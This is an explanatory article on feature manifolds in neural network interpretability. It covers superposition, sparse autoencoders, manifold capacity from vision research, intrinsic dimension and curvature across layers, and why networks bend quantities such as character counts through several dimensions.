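# Features as manifolds: the shape of the activations that share a feature

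## What is a feature's activation set, and why call it a manifold?

A feature manifold is the curve or surface that a neural network's internal activity traces as one property of the input changes, such as the hue of an object in a photograph or the year mentioned in a sentence. The idea is part of interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internals. Researchers run many inputs that share a property through a network, record one layer's output for each, and study the shape that these outputs form together.

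### Activations, features and directions

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. The list a layer produces for a given input is the layer's activation. If the list has d numbers, the activation is a point in d-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. In large language models, d is in the thousands. Most of these models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each token. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and an activation in a language model usually means the residual stream at one token and one layer.

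A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the term hard to define and offered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper that set much of the field's vocabulary. Their examples include curves and dog snouts in images and the gender of a word. Some features are only present or absent, while others, such as a year, also take a value.

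The linear representation hypothesis is the usual account of how a layer holds many features at once. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …, where w₁, w₂, … are the directions of the features present and a₁, a₂, … are how strongly each is active. The classic evidence comes from vectors for single words, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

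If the directions had to be exactly perpendicular, a layer with d dimensions could represent at most d features. In superposition, the network represents more features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network kept more than two, in directions that were no longer all perpendicular. Five directions in a plane can form a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart, so one active feature also registers as about 0.31 of each neighbour. This interference does little harm if few features are active together, because the network can subtract a small threshold and set any negative result to zero.

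A high-dimensional space can hold many more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane can. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, the number of unit vectors that fit in n dimensions with pairwise overlaps within ε grows at least exponentially in ε²n, for any ε between 0 and 1.

Two tools recur throughout this research, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and principal component analysis (PCA). An SAE is a second network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes an encoder that turns the activation into a long list of coefficients, most of them zero, and a decoder that multiplies each coefficient by its direction and adds up the results. Training penalises both rebuilding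 error and lack of sparsity. A dictionary direction together with its coefficient is called an SAE latent. PCA, which is much older and simpler, finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers typically plot activations along the first two or three of these directions.

### The raw set and the part that encodes the feature

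Fix a feature f and a layer L, and write h_L(x) for the activation that an input x produces at that layer. The activation set of f is

{ h_L(x) : x has f }

that is, every activation at layer L from an input with the feature. In practice nobody has the whole set, only a sample. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, took 40 concept words, found 100 passages from Wikipedia for each, and recorded the activation at the word every time. Each word gives a cloud of 100 points. They borrowed the construction from neuroscience, where the responses of a population of neurons to one category of stimulus, across all the ways the stimulus can vary, form the same kind of cloud.

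The activation at "lemon" in a recipe carries information about the recipe, the grammar of the sentence and the position in the passage, as well as the word itself. The activation set therefore varies with everything in the input. People often confuse this set with the feature manifold, which covers only the part of each activation that encodes the feature, across all the feature's values.

Separating the two requires some assumption about how the parts combine. The common one is that they add. In the form that Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, gives it,

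h_L(x) = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + φₘ(zₘ) + η

Here zᵢ is the value that feature i takes in the input, φᵢ maps each possible value to a vector, and η is everything else. The feature manifold of feature i is the set of all vectors φᵢ(z) as z runs through its possible values. If φᵢ(zᵢ) = zᵢwᵢ, where wᵢ is a fixed direction and zᵢ is a non-negative strength, then the manifold is a ray from zero. If every feature has this form, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis, which is therefore the simplest case of the additive model. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use nearly the same formula, with only a few terms active on any one input, but they describe it as a scenario they can analyse, not a claim about real networks.

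Under the additive model, the raw set is the feature manifold with the whole cloud that the other terms produce attached to each of its points. If that cloud is wide, it hides the manifold. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) encountered this in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, with 188 stars, constellations and other night-sky objects. They put each name into 25 prompts about what lies near it, such as "the closest constellation to X is". In most of the seven models they tried, the objects' positions on the celestial sphere could be read from the top eight principal components. With prompts on other matters, such as a star's temperature or the origin of its name, the same objects gave a different activation set, and the sphere almost vanished from those eight components.

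The obvious way to recover the manifold is to average the activations over all inputs that share a feature value v. If the feature's value is independent of everything else in the input, this average equals φ(v) plus a vector that is the same for every v, so the averages trace a shifted copy of the feature manifold. In real text, the value is rarely independent. Sentences that mention 1944 are about war more often than sentences that mention 1984, so the average changes with the topic as well as the year. Even without this problem, averages reveal little about the activations of single tokens. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) notes that averages can fall along a line while the individual activations sit in several separate clumps.

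When researchers control the input, they can do better by holding everything else fixed. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this with MolmoBot, a robot-control network that runs in a simulator. The study defines the geometry of a quantity as the path the average activation takes when only that quantity changes. The path could in principle depend on the values at which the other quantities are fixed, but if the additive model holds, changing those values only shifts the path without changing its shape.

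If word and context each contribute a separate term, as the additive account assumes, then a given change of context should add the same vector to every word's activation. Hu and colleagues in effect tested this by moving about 1,000 words from a neutral prompt into prompts that stressed, for instance, sensory properties or typical situations. The shifts had a common component, but those for individual words deviated from the average direction by roughly 38 to 50 degrees (root mean square), depending on the language model and layer. The deviation was larger for abstract words than for concrete ones. The additive account could still hold if a prompt about sensory properties brings in different features for "lemon" than for "justice", and each of these adds. That defense is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute. The additive account is best treated as a working approximation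 that is more reliable when the inputs differ in few ways.

### Lines, loops and sheets

Informally, a manifold is a set that looks like ordinary flat space when you zoom in far enough on any of its points. A line is a manifold, and so is a loop, because a short enough piece of a loop is nearly straight. A sheet of paper is also a manifold, whether it is flat or rolled up. A figure of eight is not, because its crossing point never looks like a single line, however far you zoom in. A sub-manifold is a manifold that sits inside a larger space, such as a feature manifold in activation space.

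Two numbers describe a manifold's size. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to say where on the manifold a point lies. It is one for the line and the loop, and two for the sheet. The embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the manifold. It is one for a straight line, two for a circle, and three for a loop that also bends up and down. A rolled sheet has an embedding dimension of three, although its intrinsic dimension is two.

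In networks, a feature's manifold can have far fewer dimensions than the subspace that contains it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a language model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the current line. That count is a single number, so its manifold is a curve. The average activations for 150 different counts follow a curve that winds through a six-dimensional subspace. The night sky gives a surface, because a point on the celestial sphere takes two coordinates, and a round sphere needs three dimensions to contain it.

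Superposition also applies to manifolds. Each manifold occupies a small subspace instead of a single direction, and these subspaces must be nearly perpendicular to one another. Crowding starts once the manifolds' embedding dimensions add up to more than d.

Many of the sets called manifolds are separate points rather than curves. The days of the week, for example, give only seven average activations, and a researcher drew the loop that connects them in the picture. Mathematicians also require manifolds to meet smoothness conditions that real activations may not satisfy. In a footnote, Bhalla and colleagues call the word "partly convention" and "partly hope". In this field, it usually means a low-dimensional structure, possibly curved, on or near which the activations appear to lie.

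### Strength turns a curve into a cone

A feature can have a strength as well as a value. For example, a text can mention the colour red in passing or discuss it at length. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) separates strength from value by writing each feature's contribution as ρv. The non-negative number ρ measures how strongly the feature is present, and v is a vector of length one whose direction encodes the value. If v never changes, the feature is again represented by a fixed direction.

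When v does change, the geometry follows from a requirement that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah proposed in *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of notes from Anthropic's interpretability team. For a representation to count as linear, features must combine by addition and a feature's intensity must act by scaling. Lowering the intensity therefore moves any point on the curve of values along a straight ray towards zero. Together, the rays from every point form a cone, made up of ever smaller copies of the curve that shrink to nothing at the tip. (Olah allows that a constant offset may put the tip somewhere other than zero.) A loop off to one side of zero gives the surface of an ice-cream cone, and a loop centred on zero gives a flat disc. In both cases the set gains one intrinsic dimension, for strength. A researcher who wants only the curve can rescale each isolated vector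 to length one, as Modell and colleagues do before they draw their pictures.

In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) tested whether tangent spaces can separate straight features from circular ones. The tangent space at a point of a manifold is the flat space through zero that runs parallel to the manifold there. A point on a ray from zero lies in its own tangent space, because the ray runs in the direction of the point, whereas the arrow from zero to a point on a circle around zero is at right angles to the tangent space. Projecting an activation onto the tangent space should therefore keep the straight features and remove the circular ones. They trained a small network, with a residual stream of 16 dimensions, both to add numbers modulo 53, which such networks do using circles, and to reproduce a sparse list of eight numbers. With the better of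 their two methods for estimating the tangent space, keeping only the tangent part of the activation left the list task almost intact and reduced the addition to chance. Keeping only the perpendicular part preserved the addition and ruined the list task.

The circles in that network had a fixed size, however. A circular feature that also varied in strength would form a cone, and since a cone consists of rays, the projection would keep it along with the straight features. How often real features vary in strength this way is an open question, and it matters for SAEs. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds and found that an SAE could use dozens of latents on a plain circle, each covering a short arc, with the loss still falling. On shapes that also varied in strength, the gains from adding latents levelled off early.

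### Dog and hue

Modell and colleagues treat a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them. The set may be a single value, a tree of categories, or a continuous range such as an interval or a circle. If the network continuously maps each value to its own vector, these vectors form a feature manifold with the same connections and holes as the set of values, so an interval gives a curve, a circle gives a loop, and m separate values give m separate points.

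If the feature "dog" is only present or absent, it has one value, and its feature manifold is a point, or a ray if the feature has a strength. Its activation set has more structure, because it includes activations for terriers and wolfhounds, asleep and running, in sun and in shadow. We can ask how far this set spreads, in how many directions, and how well separated it is from the set for cats. Vision researchers call such a set an object manifold, and they measure a layer's capacity, which is how many of these manifolds it can keep separable. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) makes the same point with trees, which may be bonsai or redwoods, green or bare. Researchers disagree about whether such variation belongs to one feature or amounts to several others.

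Unlike "dog", hue takes values around a colour wheel, and its shape depends on φ itself. The vectors may or may not form a closed loop, with red next to purple, and that loop may lie flat or bend. Differences between inputs in brightness or wording, which were the subject for "dog", are a nuisance here.

Many features fall in between. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to locate concepts such as animals, countries, weekdays and years in language models. Its method for curved manifolds averages the activations for each value and fits a smooth curve through the averages, which works for weekdays and years because they have an order. Animals have no such order, so the comparison for them was limited to simpler objects, such as single directions and flat subspaces with an offset. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* found both kinds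 of feature in one robot's network. The robot's gripper is open or closed, and the activations fall into two groups. Its wrist could in theory turn full circle, but the joint has limits, and the activations trace an open arc.

### What depends on the shape

A later layer first takes weighted sums of an activation's entries, so it matters which functions of a feature's value those sums can produce. If the years lie along a straight line, a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with the year. If the line bends into a parabola, so that φ(z) contains both z and z², a weighted sum can also peak at any chosen year and fall away on both sides. Each further bend into a new dimension adds more functions. Modell found more than one such function in Llama 2-7b, an open language model. In its activations for the names of 29,503 songs, films and books, the release year was linearly readable, and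 the decade was approximately so.

The shape also determines which interventions keep the activation among those that the model normally produces. Steering, or changing activations during a run to see how the output changes, usually moves them in a straight line. Between two points on a loop, that line crosses the empty middle. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered a language model from one weekday to another along a straight line and along a curve fitted to the activations. The probability passed through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between non-neighbouring days along the straight line. For some concepts, the model favoured words unrelated to the question at the line's midpoint.

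A linear probe, which is a weighted sum fitted to predict a feature's value, can miss all of this and still predict well, because it may need only a few directions and the manifold can have any shape in the rest. For example, a probe can predict MolmoBot's distance to its target, which is a single number. But *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that separate probes for distances under and over 15 centimetres point in nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine of 0.04. Erasing the directions that encode the long range left the short range readable, and vice versa. Plotted against the two probes, the activations form an L, with one arm for the approach and the other for the grasp.

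## What did the study of object manifolds in vision show?

Researchers first grouped neural responses by shared content to explain how brains recognise objects. A dog produces different neural responses when it turns, comes closer or walks into the shade, yet primates recognise it in a fraction of a second. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, linked the difficulty of recognition to the format of the responses across a population of neurons, and to a property they named "object tangling". On this view, object manifolds, the sets of responses to each object, are so entangled early in the visual system that no flat boundary can separate them, and later stages untangle them.

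*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) notes that even late sensory areas remain sensitive to properties such as position and pose. So the brain doesn't seem to shrink each object's manifold to a point, which would require a final stage that responds identically to every view of a dog, for example. Recognition seems to need manifolds that are easy to separate, and these can still be large. Deep networks were a natural place to test this idea, since *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) describes the brain's solution as a largely feedforward cascade of computations.

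### How many manifolds can a layer keep separable?

Chung and colleagues turned "easy to separate" into a number. It is simplest to start with single points. Take P points in N dimensions, give each one a plus or a minus by tossing a coin, and look for a hyperplane through the origin with all the pluses on one side and all the minuses on the other. (A hyperplane is a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space, such as a line in a plane.) If no points are lined up in a special way, the number of labellings for which such a hyperplane exists is

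2 × [ C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1) ]

out of 2^P, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For four points in a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. The same fraction, one half, comes out whenever P = 2N. In high dimensions the change around this ratio is abrupt: if P/N is slightly below 2, almost every random labelling is separable, and if it is slightly above 2, almost none is.

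The question is the same for manifolds, except that every point on a manifold must get the same label. The critical value of P/N is the manifold capacity, α. The labels are random so that α measures how well a layer supports any grouping of the objects, instead of one particular task.

If the manifolds shrink to points, the capacity is 2. At the other extreme, each manifold extends without end through a flat D-dimensional subspace. The direction perpendicular to the hyperplane must then be perpendicular to all D directions of all P manifolds, which leaves N − PD dimensions in which to separate the P centres. Applying the point capacity of 2 to these centres gives P = 2(N − PD), so α = 1/(D + ½), or about 0.05 for D = 20. The capacity for real manifolds lies between these limits and depends on their size and shape.

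To find out where, Chung and colleagues used the fact that one point per manifold is enough to determine the best hyperplane, the one with the widest margin. They call this the anchor point. It lies on the manifold or inside its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains the manifold. A manifold has no fixed anchor point, because the relevant point depends on where the other manifolds are and how they are labelled. Averaging over these possibilities gives the manifold radius R and the manifold dimension D_M:

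R² = ⟨ ‖s‖² ⟩  and  D_M = ⟨ (t · ŝ)² ⟩

Here s is the anchor point's offset from the manifold's centre, in units of the centre's distance from the origin, and ŝ is s rescaled to length one. The vector t has random normal entries that represent the influence of all the other manifolds, and the angle brackets denote the average. R is the manifold's typical size relative to its distance from the origin, and D_M is roughly the number of directions over which its anchor points spread.

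When D_M is large and R is not small, the capacity is approximately

α ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D_M

With D_M = 20 and R = 0.8, this is 2.56/20, or about 0.13. A layer with 4,096 units could then keep about 525 such objects separable under random labels.

Manifold dimension differs from both intrinsic dimension and embedding dimension. Chung and colleagues calculated it for a closed curve that winds through D dimensions, as the responses to a rotating object might. The curve's intrinsic dimension is one and its embedding dimension is D. Its manifold dimension is about 2 log D when the curve is small compared with its distance from the origin, and approaches D as the curve grows.

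### From pixels to the last layer

In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) applied the theory to the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They drew 50 classes at a time from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and treated the activations for each class as one manifold. They used either all of the roughly 1,000 images in a class or only the 10% that a trained AlexNet had assigned to the class most confidently. At each layer, from the pixels to the last layer before the classifier, they sampled 4,096 units at random and computed capacity, radius and dimension.

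In AlexNet, with the most confident 10% of images, the manifold dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last. The radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. According to the formula, these changes would raise capacity from about 0.02 to 0.13. In all three networks, most of the gain came in the last layers. The dimension rose in some intermediate layers before it fell.

At the pixels, a class of photographs is hardly distinguishable from a random set of photographs, and its "dimension" mostly reflects how many images the researchers used. Cohen and colleagues used the theory to derive that M random points have a dimension of about 0.73M, a radius of about 1.46 and a capacity of 2/M. For 100 points, that is a dimension of 73 and a capacity of 0.02, close to what they measured at the pixels. When they shuffled the images among the classes, the values stayed near this level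 in every layer.

Capacity rose only slightly from layer to layer in an untrained AlexNet, so the effect depends on training. Some of the effect was inevitable, because the final step of these networks is a linear classifier, and a network that classifies well must make its classes separable by that point. How the networks make them separable is more informative. To compare the effects of size and dimension, Cohen and colleagues replaced the manifolds with balls of the same dimension but kept the radius at its pixel value. These balls had 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones, whereas balls with the manifolds' actual radius but the pixel dimension improved little. Lower dimension therefore accounts for most of the gain. The manifolds' centres also became less correlated with one another in deeper layers, which helps because clustered centres are hard to separate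 under random labels.

No single operation in the networks did all of this, and only sequences of operations brought consistent improvement. Setting negative values to zero usually reduced the radius and the correlations but raised the dimension. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of the image, reduced the radius and the dimension but usually raised the correlations.

### Why the theory needs no smooth surface

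Cohen and colleagues repeated the analysis on manifolds that were smooth, at least in pixel space. They took one image of each object and shifted or sheared it by continuously varying amounts, up to 16 pixels in an image 64 pixels wide. Capacity again rose with depth, by almost a factor of 100 for the largest distortions. The main difference was that the first convolutional layer removed much of the variation from shifts, whereas variation among photographs of a class shrank gradually across layers.

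The theory covers both cases because it doesn't require a "manifold" to be smooth. Any bounded set of points qualifies, including a finite one. The examples that Chung and colleagues solved include polytopes, the many-cornered solids that finite sets of points span. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), which uses a later form of the theory, defines capacity for finite collections of points from the start. A trained network's high capacity therefore cannot show that its activations for "dog" form a smooth or even connected surface. Separate clumps for terriers and wolfhounds would allow equally high capacity if they were compact and far from the other classes.

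Capacity also leaves out most of what researchers want to know about feature manifolds. A hyperplane that separates two sets also separates their convex hulls, so a ring has the same capacity as the disc it encloses. Whether hue forms a closed loop, or neighbouring years lie next to each other, does not affect capacity as long as the hull is unchanged. Cohen and colleagues say they did not address how a network might represent variables such as pose. Their analysis treats pose as part of the variation that a good layer should reduce, whereas a researcher who studies pose as a feature wants to map it.

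### Do dimension and curvature follow a pattern across layers?

Other researchers measured properties of the surface itself. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations for whole image datasets. The method, TwoNN, uses only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a surface with many dimensions, the volume around a point grows quickly with distance, so the second neighbour is usually only slightly further away than the first. The estimate is one divided by the average logarithm of the ratio of the second distance to the first. If the second neighbour is typically 5% further away, the estimated dimension is about 20.

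The estimated dimensions were orders of magnitude smaller than the number of units in each layer. They rose over the first layers and then fell towards the last, a pattern later researchers call a hunchback. The estimate for a network's last hidden layer predicted the network's accuracy on new images. Ansuini and colleagues did not find these results in untrained networks or in networks trained on random labels. They concluded that networks that generalise turn their data into manifolds that are low-dimensional but "not necessarily flat".

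Schulte and Rügamer (2026) proved in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the rising half of the profile cannot be a rise in true intrinsic dimension. Almost every standard layer is a Lipschitz map, which means it can stretch distances by at most some factor L. All the data within a distance r of a point therefore ends up within Lr of that point's image. Intrinsic dimension describes how fast the amount of data around a point shrinks as r goes to zero, and such a map cannot make it shrink faster, so the true dimension can only stay the same or fall from layer to layer. Their estimates nevertheless rose in image classifiers, in single ImageNet classes and in three language models.

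They traced the rise in the language models to changes in the distances between points. Over the early layers, a point's near and far neighbours move away from it by similar amounts, so the ratios between their distances approach one and the estimated dimension rises. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* had suggested a related explanation in 2023. If one coordinate of a manifold is stretched far more than the others, a finite sample looks like a line, and the measured dimension is one. A layer that evens out the coordinates would then seem to add dimensions that the manifold already had.

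It is less clear what the estimates do measure. Schulte and Rügamer found that they rise and fall together with an entropy that is high when variance is spread evenly over many linear directions. Ansuini and colleagues, however, had reported that linear estimates of dimension did not show the hunchback. The two findings may be compatible, because the linear estimate in that line of work counts the principal components needed for 90% of the variance, while the entropy depends on the whole distribution. Either way, the hunchback appears in many networks, and "intrinsic dimension" is probably the wrong name for what the estimates measure. The proof does not affect the manifold dimension of Cohen and colleagues, which describes spread at a finite size and can rise from one layer to the next.

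Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, measured curvature in six VGG and ResNet networks, each trained on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Curvature depends on second derivatives, and estimating them requires many points very close together. Real photographs are too far apart, so they made 1,024 slightly altered copies of each image by removing different combinations of its faintest components. They passed the copies through the network, fitted a flat tangent space to the resulting activations, and measured how strongly the activations bent away from it.

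In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, average curvature rose from 0.00016 at the input to 3.0 at the output. In all the trained networks, curvature rose early, reached a long plateau and then increased sharply at the end. In untrained VGG networks, curvature behaved much the same way for the first half of the profile but then fell to almost zero. Networks with a larger final jump, relative to their average curvature, were more accurate. Ansuini and colleagues had suspected strong curvature because PCA needed far more dimensions than the estimated intrinsic dimension. Kaufman and Azencot found that this gap did not rise and fall with curvature from layer to layer.

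If the measurements are right, a network can separate classes without flattening their manifolds, since the manifolds bend most at the output, where the classes are easiest to tell apart. But the copies differ from the original only in faint detail, so the curvature describes a tiny artificial patch around one photograph, not the path from one pose of a dog to another. The number of tangent directions comes from TwoNN, which has the problems just described. Curvature also depends on scale. A sphere a tenth of the size curves ten times as sharply, so a comparison between layers has to account for differences in the size of their activations.

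### The same tools on language models

More recent work applies this theory to text. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) builds a manifold for each category from the embedding vectors of all sentences with that label, and uses capacity to study how prompts adapt a language model to a task. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) track how capacity changes from token to token instead of from layer to layer. They had the open-weight model Ministral 3 8B Reasoning evaluate 256 nested logical expressions step by step in writing. At fixed places in the written solutions, they divided the 256 activations into two groups by whether a given sub-expression was true or false.

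Every labelling of only 256 points in thousands of dimensions is separable, so separability alone would be uninformative. Chun and colleagues therefore projected the activations onto random subspaces and measured how few dimensions were enough to keep true and false apart. Capacity is the number of groups, here two, divided by this minimum number of dimensions. It peaked just before the model wrote a sub-expression's value, then dropped almost to the level of random data. It rose again, less strongly, when the model needed the value for a larger expression. This second peak remained when the prompt made the model write asterisks in place of the intermediate values, which suggests it does not merely reflect preparation to write "true" or "false". Two other models showed similar peaks on the same task.

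A linear probe, however, could still read the value with over 90% accuracy while the model processed the next two sub-expressions. Chun and colleagues interpret this as a difference between information that the model retains and information that is ready for use. The measurements support a weaker claim: low capacity means that the value takes more dimensions to read, but a later layer could in principle still read it by computing the same weighted sum as the probe. The timing of the peaks is consistent with the model preparing a value when the computation requires it, but does not show that the peaks cause the correct answers.

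## Why would a network bend one quantity through several dimensions?

A network's later layers can use a quantity such as a year only if its values stay distinguishable. A single direction could store these values in order, but researchers often find curves that bend through several dimensions. The bends may let later layers compute more from the value, fit more distinguishable values into a small space, or result from patterns in the training data. These explanations could all be true, but they make different predictions about when a curve bends and what shape it takes.

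### A circle with a ripple

Let z be an angle, such as a hue or the time of year, and suppose a layer represents it by four numbers:

φ(z) = (cos z, sin z, cos 3z, sin 3z) / √2

The first two numbers trace a circle. The other two go round three times for each time the first two go round once, which adds a ripple. The curve is still a closed loop with an intrinsic dimension of one, but its embedding dimension is four. Every point on it has length one, so the dot product of two points is also their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them at the origin. For two values of z that differ by d, this is (cos d + cos 3d)/2, compared with cos d on a plain circle.

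| Difference d | Plain circle | Rippled circle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 60° | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 150° | −0.87 | −0.43 |
| 180° | −1 | −1 |

On the plain circle, similarity falls steadily as two values move apart. On the rippled circle, similarity drops below zero, climbs back to 0.25 at 120 degrees and then falls to −1. This rebound is called ringing, a term from signal processing for the oscillation that accompanies a sharp peak.

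The ripple also makes the loop longer. As z changes, the point moves √5 (about 2.2) times as fast as it would on the plain circle, so neighbouring values are farther apart by the same factor, although the activations are no larger.

### What later layers can read

A weighted sum of the plain circle's coordinates gives a wave with one broad hump per turn. The ripple adds waves with three humps, and a sum of both kinds can have a narrower peak. If the weights are φ(z₀), the sum is the similarity to z₀, which falls to half its peak about 28 degrees away, compared with 60 degrees on the plain circle. A unit that subtracts 0.3 from this sum and sets negative results to zero removes the ringing and responds only within about 34 degrees of z₀.

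A weighted sum of this loop's coordinates cannot produce every function of the time of year. Opposite points on the loop are exact negatives of each other, so a sum that peaks at the spring equinox must have its lowest value at the autumn equinox. Peaking at both equinoxes requires waves with two humps per turn, and the loop would need more dimensions to include them.

Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) prove a general theorem of this kind in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*. They study features that are functions over some space, such as a belief that assigns a probability to every location. Their probe gives each point of the space its own vector, and the dot product of that vector with the activation is the function's value at that point. The theorem is that the shape these vectors form completely determines which functions the activations can represent linearly.

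For feature manifolds, Modell writes the curve as

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

where d is the embedding dimension, the u's are independent directions and the f's are uncorrelated functions of the value. A weighted sum with weights w then gives (w·u₁)f₁(z) + … + (w·u_d)f_d(z). Because the directions are independent, some choice of w produces any combination of the f's, and no choice produces anything else. A curve that fills d dimensions therefore makes exactly d independent functions readable, apart from constants.

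Modell and colleagues work out how many dimensions it takes to read polynomials of a value z, between 0 and 1, from a vector of length one. An arc in two dimensions is enough to read z itself, with one coordinate proportional to z and the other keeping the length constant. Reading every polynomial up to order p takes p + 2 dimensions, because the vector needs coordinates proportional to 1, z, z², …, zᵖ and one more to keep the length constant. For example, a unit that responds to the years of both world wars but not to the years between them needs a function with two peaks and a dip. A polynomial with that shape must be at least of order four, so the curve needs six dimensions under this scheme.

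Any curve in d dimensions makes d functions readable, however the bends arose, so none of this proves that networks bend their curves for the sake of readout. The explanation becomes testable only when it predicts which functions will be readable, namely ones that later layers need. The year and decade functions that Modell found in Llama 2-7b are plausible candidates, though a linear probe explained only 34% to 44% of the variance of the decade functions on held-out works. Modell also tested 17,381 places in the United States. After a rotation that concentrates each function on as few places as possible, many of the 32 most readable functions picked out single states. People often write about "the eighties" or "Texas", so keeping these groupings readable would be useful for a language model.

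*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* gives a more specific reason for the extra dimensions, which is that they help a model compare two quantities. To break lines correctly, a model must compare the number of characters on the current line with the line width. If each number lies along a single direction, a dot product just multiplies them, so the result grows with both and has no peak where they match. A loop avoids this problem. In the rippled circle, turning the first pair of coordinates by an angle δ and the second pair by 3δ moves every point φ(z) to φ(z + δ). The dot product of a turned point with another point on the loop is therefore greatest when the second value exceeds the first by δ. The study found that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, twist the count curve in much this way.

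### Packing 150 counts into six dimensions

The line-break study examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. The researchers took ordinary prose, replaced its line breaks with new ones at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters, and averaged the activations at each character count. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Even so, the 150 averages after layer 2 lie along a curve, and it takes six principal components to account for 95% of their variance. The curve looks like a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three.

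A linear probe can miss such bends. Its R² of 0.985 is high, but if counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would still be about five characters, enough to misjudge whether a short word fits. A classifier with a separate probe for each count had a similar error, so the imprecision seems to come from the activations rather than the linear probe.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* argues against representing counts along a straight line. Neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to stand out from noise, so the activation for 150 would have to be far larger than the activation for 1. Transformers also rescale activations before each layer uses them, which preserves mainly their direction. Measured from zero, the directions to points on a straight line span at most 180 degrees, or about 1.2 degrees per count. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take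 150 dimensions, and a miscount by one would change the activation as much as a miscount by a hundred. A curve that winds through a few dimensions keeps the activations at similar lengths, puts close counts close together and still leaves room between distant ones.

This compromise causes ringing. Suppose we want 150 unit vectors around a circle, each similar to its near neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. The table of their similarities has a narrow ridge along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because the pattern is the same at every point of the circle, it can be written exactly as a sum of waves of increasing frequency. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps only the strongest waves, and a narrow peak made from too few waves overshoots on both sides. The similarity between Haiku's average activations follows this pattern, being high for close counts, negative for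 counts further apart, and positive again beyond that.

The researchers also obtained ringing without choosing the waves in advance. They simulated 100 points on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions, joining the ends of the sequence into a circle to avoid boundary effects. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side, a number close to the probes' typical error, and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled loop, and the similarities between them showed two rings. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions increased both the curvature and the ringing. In three dimensions the loop resembled the seam of a baseball, much like Modell and colleagues' plots of hues, dates and years.

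If packing causes the bends, a quantity with a smaller range should need fewer dimensions. The number of characters left on the line fits this prediction, since two components hold 92% of the variance of the averages for values under 40. The curve should also bend more, and the ringing should grow, as the estimate of the count gets more precise. In successive layers, the probes' similarity peaks did become narrower and their secondary rings higher.

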